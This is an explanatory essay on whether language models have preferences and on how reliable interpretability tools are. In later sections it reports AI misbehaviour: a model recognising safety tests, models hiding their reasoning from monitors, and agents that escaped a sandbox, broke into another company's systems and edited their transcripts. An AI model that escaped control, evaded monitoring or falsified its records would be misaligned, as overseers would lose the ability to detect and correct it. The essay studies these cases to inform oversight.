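Testing an explanation on new situations assumes that the preference carries over to them. A study from June 2026 tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects anything besides its choices between them. Its result raises the long-debated philosophical question of what must be true of a system before it makes sense to say that it wants something.

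### Working for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* started by fitting utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted the models' choices well. In three of its four domains, every outcome was a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 Buddhists, 60 giraffes or one person from Norway. In the fourth, the outcomes were policies, such as a Green New Deal or a total ban on abortion. The rankings made sense in at least one respect, because the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

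The researchers then gave the models ordinary writing tasks: an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical incident, and a translation from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, compared the two texts and either picked the better one or declared a tie.

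The models didn't write better when a preferred outcome was at stake, as they should have if they cared about these outcomes in the way their choices suggest. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The win rate didn't rise with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

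A null result like this could mean only that the test was too blunt, so the researchers ran the same competition with other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Win rate of the text from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |
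| Preferred outcome against help for a children's hospital | 48.6% |

The models evidently had room to improve, and the judges could tell when they did. If preferences had an effect nearly as large as that of asking for effort, it would have shown up.

The results for harmful outcomes are harder to reconcile with the study's conclusion. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, but did not report the models' utilities for them. If the models would rank these causes at the bottom, then an outcome they disfavoured did change their work, in the direction that a preference would predict. Perhaps only very bad outcomes have this effect. Alternatively, although the researchers had removed outright refusals, the harmful text may have triggered a milder trained reluctance to help that involved no weighing of outcomes. Fitting utilities to the harmful causes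 as well would help to separate these explanations.

The models wrote no better for 1,000 human lives than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. This weakens the objection that, in the three domains where even the dispreferred outcome was a life saved, a person who cared about every life would also have done their best each time. A better objection is that the prompts told the models to focus solely on the task, which an obedient model could take as a reason to ignore the sponsor. The researchers also left out the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

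The gap may depend on the kind of behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Slama et al., 2026) reports that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is close to choosing one, so it isn't surprising that a model's ranking of outcomes predicts its advice.

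This makes the word "preference" more ambiguous for models than for people. Economists who infer a person's preference from a choice usually expect it to affect other behaviour too, such as how long the person would work for what they chose. For these seven models, "it prefers saving 60 giraffes to saving one jellyfish" can be an accurate prediction of answers without describing a motive. The researchers conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". That is right if the concern is a model secretly working towards the outcomes it favours. It is less reassuring for a model that ranks patients or recommends policies, because biased choices there cause harm directly.

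### One set of choices, three agents

Even a complete record of a model's choices and efforts would not be enough to determine what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about inferring human preferences from behaviour, but its argument applies to anything that makes choices.

They describe an agent by two things that nobody can observe. One is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$, which is what the agent does in every situation, and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$.

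Suppose that a model always picks a safe portfolio over a risky one. At least three very different agents would do the same:

| Agent | Reward for safe | Reward for risky | How it plans | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Safe |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Safe |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always picks safe, whatever the rewards | Safe |

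The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. Let $R_\pi$ be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Let $p_g$ be the planner that takes the highest immediate reward, $-p_g$ the one that takes the lowest, and $p_\pi$ the one that ignores rewards and follows the policy. Then

$$p_g(R_\pi)=\pi,\qquad (-p_g)(-R_\pi)=\pi,\qquad p_\pi(0)=\pi$$

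Watching the agent for longer can't help, since the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. These three aren't the only candidates, because every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse agent. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the policy must together contain enough information to reproduce it, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. The minimum complexity is therefore roughly that of the policy itself. Each of the three agents above adds only a line or two of code to the policy, so all of them come close to that minimum. Reversing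 the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

The explanation we would consider correct is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of those buyers would have to include such details, and the policy alone doesn't identify them as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the favoured explanation is very short.

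To get any further, an observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as behaving sensibly. Fitting utilities already involves one, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a higher utility makes an option more likely to be chosen. If we reverse the sign of every utility and assume that the model tends to pick the worse option, the formula makes exactly the same predictions, so their accuracy can't rule out this implausible alternative.

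The competition study's results suggest that the models habitually rank outcomes without wanting the top-ranked ones, but only if we also assume that an agent that wants something will work for it. Without that assumption, someone could argue that the models do want to save lives but have a planner that acts on this only when a question asks them to choose between two options.

### Whether the internals settle it

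*Learning human preferences*, an online essay that builds on this theorem, argues that white-box access is not enough to identify a model's reward and planner, even though it gives a researcher much more than the policy. Inspection can reveal an agent's algorithm, but someone still has to decide what its parts mean, such as which hold beliefs and which hold preferences, and the same algorithm can fit several sets of labels. In a diagram where two modules both feed into a third that selects actions, the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" can be swapped. One could also label nearly the whole system "action selector" and leave "preferences" as a wire that passes information along, which again describes the agent as a creature of habit.

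If inspection shows that a model computes a number for each portfolio and that later layers pick the portfolio with the higher number, then the model is not just retrieving a stored answer for each pair. Researchers can also predict what it will do with portfolios it has never seen. The preference vector in Gemma-3-27B comes fairly close to being such a number.

The number could measure how good an option is, so that the model picks the best one, or how bad it is, so that the model perversely picks the worst. The calculation is the same either way, so deciding between these readings requires looking at what else goes with a high number. For the default assistant, Gemma's vector gives true statements higher scores than false ones. In Claude, the "blissful" vector is more active for the activities that the model tends to choose. If these signals measured badness, the models would have to treat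 truth and bliss as bad. That is a good reason to think the signals measure goodness, if a signal's links to human ideas of good and bad determine what it means in the model. This assumption is plausible for a model trained on human writing, but no measurement of activations could establish it.

The essay suggests another assumption that might help with labelling: preferences change more slowly than beliefs when an agent receives new information. By this standard, Gemma's signal looks less like a preference and more like a belief about the character the model is supposed to be playing, since changing one sentence of a biography in the prompt moved it.

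A commenter on the essay raises a more basic doubt, that no part of the system may correspond to "preferences" and the word may describe something observers calculate from many parts at once. Inspection would then find no single location for a preference, even if researchers could work out its value from the weights. Whether it would still be a real preference depends on how one defines the term.

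### Preferences as patterns in behaviour

Under interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies this view to chatbots. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), reports that a number of philosophers think language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct.

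The best argument for the view is that we already treat people this way, deciding that a neighbour wants a coffee without examining her neurons. Such attributions also do more than summarise past behaviour, as another comment on *Learning human preferences* shows with the example of a hockey game. Someone who knows that each team wants to score will expect the players to reverse direction when the teams change ends, while someone who knows only their habits ("this team skates to the left") will get this wrong.

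Wilder raises the obvious objection that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the same point. Interpretationists respond by openly adopting a normative assumption. Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version of the view, holds that we should treat the system as a more or less rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its information and purposes. This rules out agents with such strange beliefs and desires from the start. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that Dennett also requires talk of beliefs and desires to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

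Interpretationism implies almost nothing about what inspection will find. As Lederman and Mahowald explain, it requires patterns in a system's overall behaviour but no particular counterpart inside it. On this view, neither finding a preference vector nor failing to find one would settle whether a model has preferences. Inspection could still help predict behaviour in untested situations.

The relevant findings are therefore mostly about behaviour, and they are mixed. The accuracy of fitted utilities supports attributing preferences to models. The competition study counts against it, as do cases in which a model changes its answer when the order of the options changes. Dennett's extra condition makes the competition study stronger evidence against it, because describing the model as a program that ranks outcomes when asked and otherwise does its task predicts the results better than describing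 it as an agent that wants to save lives. The results fit a more modest attribution, that these models want to do what the prompt asks, since asking for more effort worked so well. But it's debatable whether this explains more than saying that developers trained them to follow instructions.

### Preferences as internal states

Representationalists locate beliefs and desires in what *AI Wellbeing* calls factors "inside the head". Two programs could give the same answer to every question about portfolios, one by estimating how each portfolio would turn out and comparing the results, the other by looking up its answers in an enormous table. A representationalist can say that only the first prefers anything, whereas an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to treat them alike. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both a model's internal representations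 and its dispositions to act.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) turns this into a research programme. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to. Chalmers argues that finding concepts inside a model is not enough, because the same concepts can occur in opposite thoughts ("kill humans" and "don't kill humans"). Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either. A model that represents the proposition that lenders often turn down a certain group might believe it or have it as a goal, and an auditor needs to know which.

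Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, then the goal of making that move. He draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind, on which what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, which is roughly what a probe measures, and on how the system uses it, which steering and patching test. His central rule for desires is, roughly, that a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. He tries to avoid the argument over whether AI systems have minds by also allowing attitudes in a looser sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

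In this draft from January 2025, Chalmers thought that the existing methods were poorly suited to goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. Those are easy to get for "there is a black tile on this square", but it is not obvious where they would come from for goals. Gilg and colleagues have since trained probes using utilities fitted to a model's choices as the right answers. This is an advance on the methods Chalmers described, but like the utilities, the probes depend on the assumption that the model tends to choose what it prefers.

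On a representational view, researchers should find an internal state that tracks how favourable an option is across many subjects and affects what the model does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: it should usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different domains, and guide behaviour. Desires can't be true or false, but the other conditions apply to them reasonably well. Gemma's preference vector works on new topics, and steering with it changes choices. But Gemma made nearly all the same choices after researchers deleted the vector, so if Gemma has a state that plays the role of a desire, the vector is at most part of it.

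The competition study would be a harder test of whether a model uses such a state, and some of its models have public weights. Researchers could read the signal at the words that describe the sponsor's outcome, and again while the model writes its essay. If the signal were strong at the outcome but steering it there never changed the essay, the model would be evaluating outcomes without acting on the evaluation. Most representationalists would hesitate to call that a desire. If steering did improve the essay, the model would be able to act on its evaluations, and the outcomes in the study would have been too weak to make it do so.

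A weak signal wouldn't prove that the preference was absent. Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from dispositions, which it would hold in its weights. People still want to see their children while thinking about tax, and a model's preference between two surgical treatments might likewise leave no trace in its activations while it translates Chinese.

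Some philosophers think having a desire takes more than having a state with the right role. On what *AI Wellbeing* calls the hedonic theory of desire, a system that cannot be conscious probably cannot have desires. Finding an evaluative signal in a model would not satisfy someone who holds this theory, because, as Chalmers points out, inferring consciousness from a computation would also require a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to consciousness.

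### Preferences that belong to a character

A more sceptical view is that talk of preferences describes only a character the model is simulating. If the model is like an author, it need not share its character's preferences, just as Shakespeare didn't have to be jealous to write Othello's lines. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether language models take part in conversations for reasons of their own, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer.

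This view explains why a sentence in the prompt can reverse a preference, and why the same emotion vectors respond to fictional people. It also fits the competition study well. A conscientious translator would do the same quality of work whichever good cause the sponsor supported, so a model playing that translator should too. Telling the model that it is "world-class" changes the character, which changes the writing. The same translator might well put less effort into work for a harmful cause. However, the researchers didn't test this explanation, and it is easy to make a character fit results that are already known.

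On this view, inspecting a model's internals should reveal signals for what the current persona favours, but no further set of preferences that stays the same when the persona changes. The opposite view is that every persona is a mask on a single hidden agent, which some researchers call a "Shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. If that were right, probes trained on several personas might pick up a common pull towards that agent's own preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a pull and found no clear sign of it.

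Their steering results on open-ended prompts support the same conclusion. Steering Gemma along the assistant's preference vector appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, but it didn't measurably make the default assistant more evil. Steering seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours. This is decent evidence against a hidden agent with strong views about everyday tasks. It provides little evidence about an agent whose preferences concern something else, such as its own continued operation, because the probes were trained only on choices between tasks. The partial transfer of probes between personas doesn't settle whether there is a hidden agent either, since several characters could share some machinery with or without one.

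Even if the sceptics are right, this may matter less than it seems. Most users meet the default assistant character, and if it screens loan applications, its preferences affect who gets a loan, whether or not the underlying model shares them. An interpretationist can attribute preferences to the character instead of the model, and a representationalist can look for the states that implement them. Wilder asks which entity should count as having the beliefs: the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with an entire conversation in its context. Much of the dispute between sceptics and interpretationists may be about which of these entities the preferences should be attributed to.

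Chalmers suggests that when a model's verdict depends on how someone prompts it, we might say that it has beliefs relative to a context but no settled belief overall, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed for people who half-believe something. The same could be true of preferences. For example, Llama 3.1 (8B) was averse to risk when full sentences described the portfolios and almost indifferent to it when the layout was compact. Researchers can measure the model's attitude to risk in either layout, and perhaps find what produces it, but there may be no further fact about how cautious the model is overall.

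## How far do researchers think inspection can be relied on?

A bank has to decide whether to let a language model screen loan applications, even if philosophers never agree on whether the model prefers anything. Inspecting the model's internals first would help only if the results were reliable, and researchers disagree about how reliable they can become. Some expect to check a model's aims before its release, much as a doctor scans a patient. Others treat inspection as one imperfect test among several, and a few would give decisions like loan screening to systems that people can understand without special tools.

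### A brain scan for models

The best-known argument for the ambitious view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants a "brain scan" for models that would have a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix any problems they found, and scan it again.

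His main reason is that behaviour is poor evidence when the suspected problem is deception. He compares testing a model by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also thinks the debate over deceptive AI is so polarised because there is no way to catch a model "red-handed" in the middle of a deceitful thought. People have to rely mostly on theoretical arguments, which some find convincing and others find laughable.

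Amodei bet that inspection would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also set a nearer goal, that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal looks hard to meet. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games, an AI agent with white-box tools missed the planted behaviour more than half the time, even in the models where those tools helped most. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the features found about 3% of the total at most.

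### Are single neurons readable after all?

Anthropic was counting features found by SAEs because most researchers had given up on reading neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that they gave up too early.

The usual explanation, called superposition, is that unrelated concepts share neurons only because a model has more concepts than neurons. If that is right, researchers learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron, and they have to separate the concepts before studying them. Cammarata thinks that concepts usually share a neuron because they are related. He describes one neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things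 it detects were unrelated.

Cammarata's most complete evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in the original version's last layer were readable, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. His evidence for language models is preliminary. From audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls his claim a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

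In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on a small share of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two similar passages.

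Researchers at Anthropic partly agree. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so the fact was readable even though no single neuron held it. A preference could well be spread across many neurons in the same way.

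Other researchers doubt that any of this changes the outlook much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

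Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Suppose that researchers understand 97% of a model's neurons, and that a decision to reject a loan depends on 100 of them. If the gaps are scattered at random, the chance that they understand all 100 is

$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$$

Even then they would know only what each neuron detects, not how the neurons combine to produce the rejection. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. This may be the most important question for preferences, since Gemma's preference vector needn't match any single neuron.

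The descriptions could also fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the two Goodfire pieces but points out that interpretability was meant to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations. Nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results hold for those companies' models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI, one of those companies, held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

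### Judging inspection by what it can do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and was disappointed with the results. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It said it would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on a concrete task.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they had repaired a test that no longer worked. (As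 the DeepMind team notes, it is hard to be sure that such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the steering.)

From cases like this, the team concludes that researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only when those fail. It regrets judging SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations, because nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy was. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. Classifiers built on SAE features mostly coped no better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, though the team had expected them to. It still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for.

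The team gives several reasons for doubting that anyone will fully understand a large model soon. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part did. Models also increasingly work through long tasks with many tool calls, which involve far more steps to explain than a single answer. The team doesn't rule out that a more ambitious approach would work with enough time and investment.

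Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He called the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

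Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the ambitious programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and he points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that inspecting internals takes more resources than questioning a model, so if researchers judge both on the same task, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement adds that the most important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for their use, citing Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted what theirs would lead to.

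These objections have some force, but they matter more for some uses of inspection than for others. Partial understanding of a model can reveal a problem, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and one reliable finding may be enough to delay a release. It is much less useful for ruling out a hidden preference. Amodei's brain scan is meant to do both. The DeepMind team looks for problems without trying to guarantee that there are none.

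### When models write down less of their reasoning

In December 2026, Anthropic moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts, but its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models at different levels of detail.

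One reason is that an easier method, monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, may be getting less effective. If a model can work out how to cheat on a task without writing about it, developers won't find signs of the cheating in its written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that the need for methods of monitoring activations has become more urgent.

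An urgent need for inspection doesn't mean that the methods work. A monitor that reads activations has to recognise the relevant signal among thousands of numbers, and researchers often check such signals against what the model writes. As models write less, that check will become weaker. But the baseline that inspection has to beat will also become weaker, so a method that adds little today could be worth using in a year.

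The other reason is that investigators need to explain real incidents, such as a Claude model attacking a real computer system or trying to hide a forbidden action. They want to know how the model represented the situation and what led it to act. Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into such investigations. They are easier than the brain scan in one respect, because investigators already know what the model did and which transcript to look at.

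Amodei saw a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence, and worried that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Better models can also speed up inspection. AI agents produced Goodfire's descriptions of neurons, and the DeepMind team counts investigations that agents can carry out among the field's successes. The tools could therefore improve along with the models they study, provided that somebody can check the agents' work. People can test a description of a neuron by using it to predict when the neuron fires, but it is harder to see how they would test an agent's report that a model has no dangerous aims.

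### The case from complexity

The best-known sceptical argument is Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard large models as complex systems, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a short account of their parts. A model may take up a terabyte, while an explanation a person can follow has to fit on a few pages, so it must leave out nearly everything. What remains may not be enough to predict what the model does.

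They still recommend looking inside models, but from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable, such as honesty. A weather forecaster similarly works with pressure and temperature instead of individual molecules. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Utility Engineering*, which used probes to look for utilities in this way.

The sceptics therefore disagree with Cammarata about the level at which to describe a model. He thinks its neurons are the natural parts to study, while they think the overall pattern matters more. So far, the evidence on preferences supports the sceptics, because the clearest results came from directions that researchers found without understanding any neurons. But the same results show that a description at this level is incomplete. Gemma made almost the same choices without its preference vector, and the vector alone can't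 explain why. Researchers who want to know why may have to trace the neurons.

A long-standing critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems commented on DeepMind's announcement, calling the change of direction "entirely foreseeable". This is a fair criticism of how much the field had invested in SAEs. But the DeepMind team changed its methods and kept working with internals, so its decision isn't evidence that inspection is hopeless.

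### Models that people can read by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black-box models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She recommends models that let people follow how each decision is made. One example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and previous offences, about as accurately as the secret program that some US courts use.

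Rudin's argument works best for data in tables, where each column already has a meaning and a rule about "number of previous offences" is easy to read. A language model's input is text, though, and no one has a list of readable rules for continuing text. The closest attempt so far is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The researchers trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed everything a given task didn't need. In a model trained on Python code, they could trace how it chooses the right quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the quoted text.

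That account is nearly complete, but it covers a very simple choice. At any given size, sparser models were easier to read but less capable. The researchers hadn't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has eight billion weights. They call the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that readable models will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. The readable transformers may also be too small to have coherent preferences.

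So no generative model that people use for decisions meets Rudin's standard today. A lender could still follow much of her advice by using a language model only to extract facts from an application, such as income and debts, and leaving the decision to a scorecard that adds up points. The language model could introduce a bias when it extracts the facts, but an employee can check each fact against the application, which nobody can do with a preference encoded in the model.

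### What outside auditors can inspect

Cammarata and his colleagues can study open models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but the developer of a closed model decides who can inspect it. For example, outsiders can read the findings of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of Claude Opus 4.6 but can't repeat the audit.

Even invited auditors may get little access to a model, as one recent investigation shows. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. They couldn't question the main model involved,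 let alone read its activations, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful edits, and METR couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, partly because of limited access and partly because current tools still struggle with long tasks involving many agents. Future tools can help only if the developer keeps the model available after an incident.

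In 2025, Amodei opposed a law requiring companies to inspect their models because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He suggested that governments instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Outsiders would then know which tests a company ran, but they would still have to trust its interpretation of the results.

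### What a rejected applicant can ask for

Someone whom a bank refuses a loan has less access to the model than any auditor. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some such people a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

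The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which may affect when people can use it.

The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that developed the model. A bank that rents a closed model can't read its activations, and Article 86 doesn't give the applicant access to them. The bank can describe its procedure, for instance that the model scored the application and an employee reviewed the score, but it will find it harder to explain why the score was low. If the bank asks the model, the answer may leave out factors that affected the score, as the résumé screeners' explanations did.

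The bank could get better evidence by changing one detail at a time and running the application again. If the model approves the loan once the applicant's debts are €5,000 lower, the debts mattered, and the applicant learns something useful. This method needs no access to the model's internals. But the bank can't test every combination of details, and it won't discover a factor that nobody thinks to change.

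Laws that require explanations can also keep such models out of some decisions. Amodei says this has already happened with mortgages, because lenders must be able to explain their assessments. A lender that uses a scorecard can meet the requirement by showing the applicant the points.
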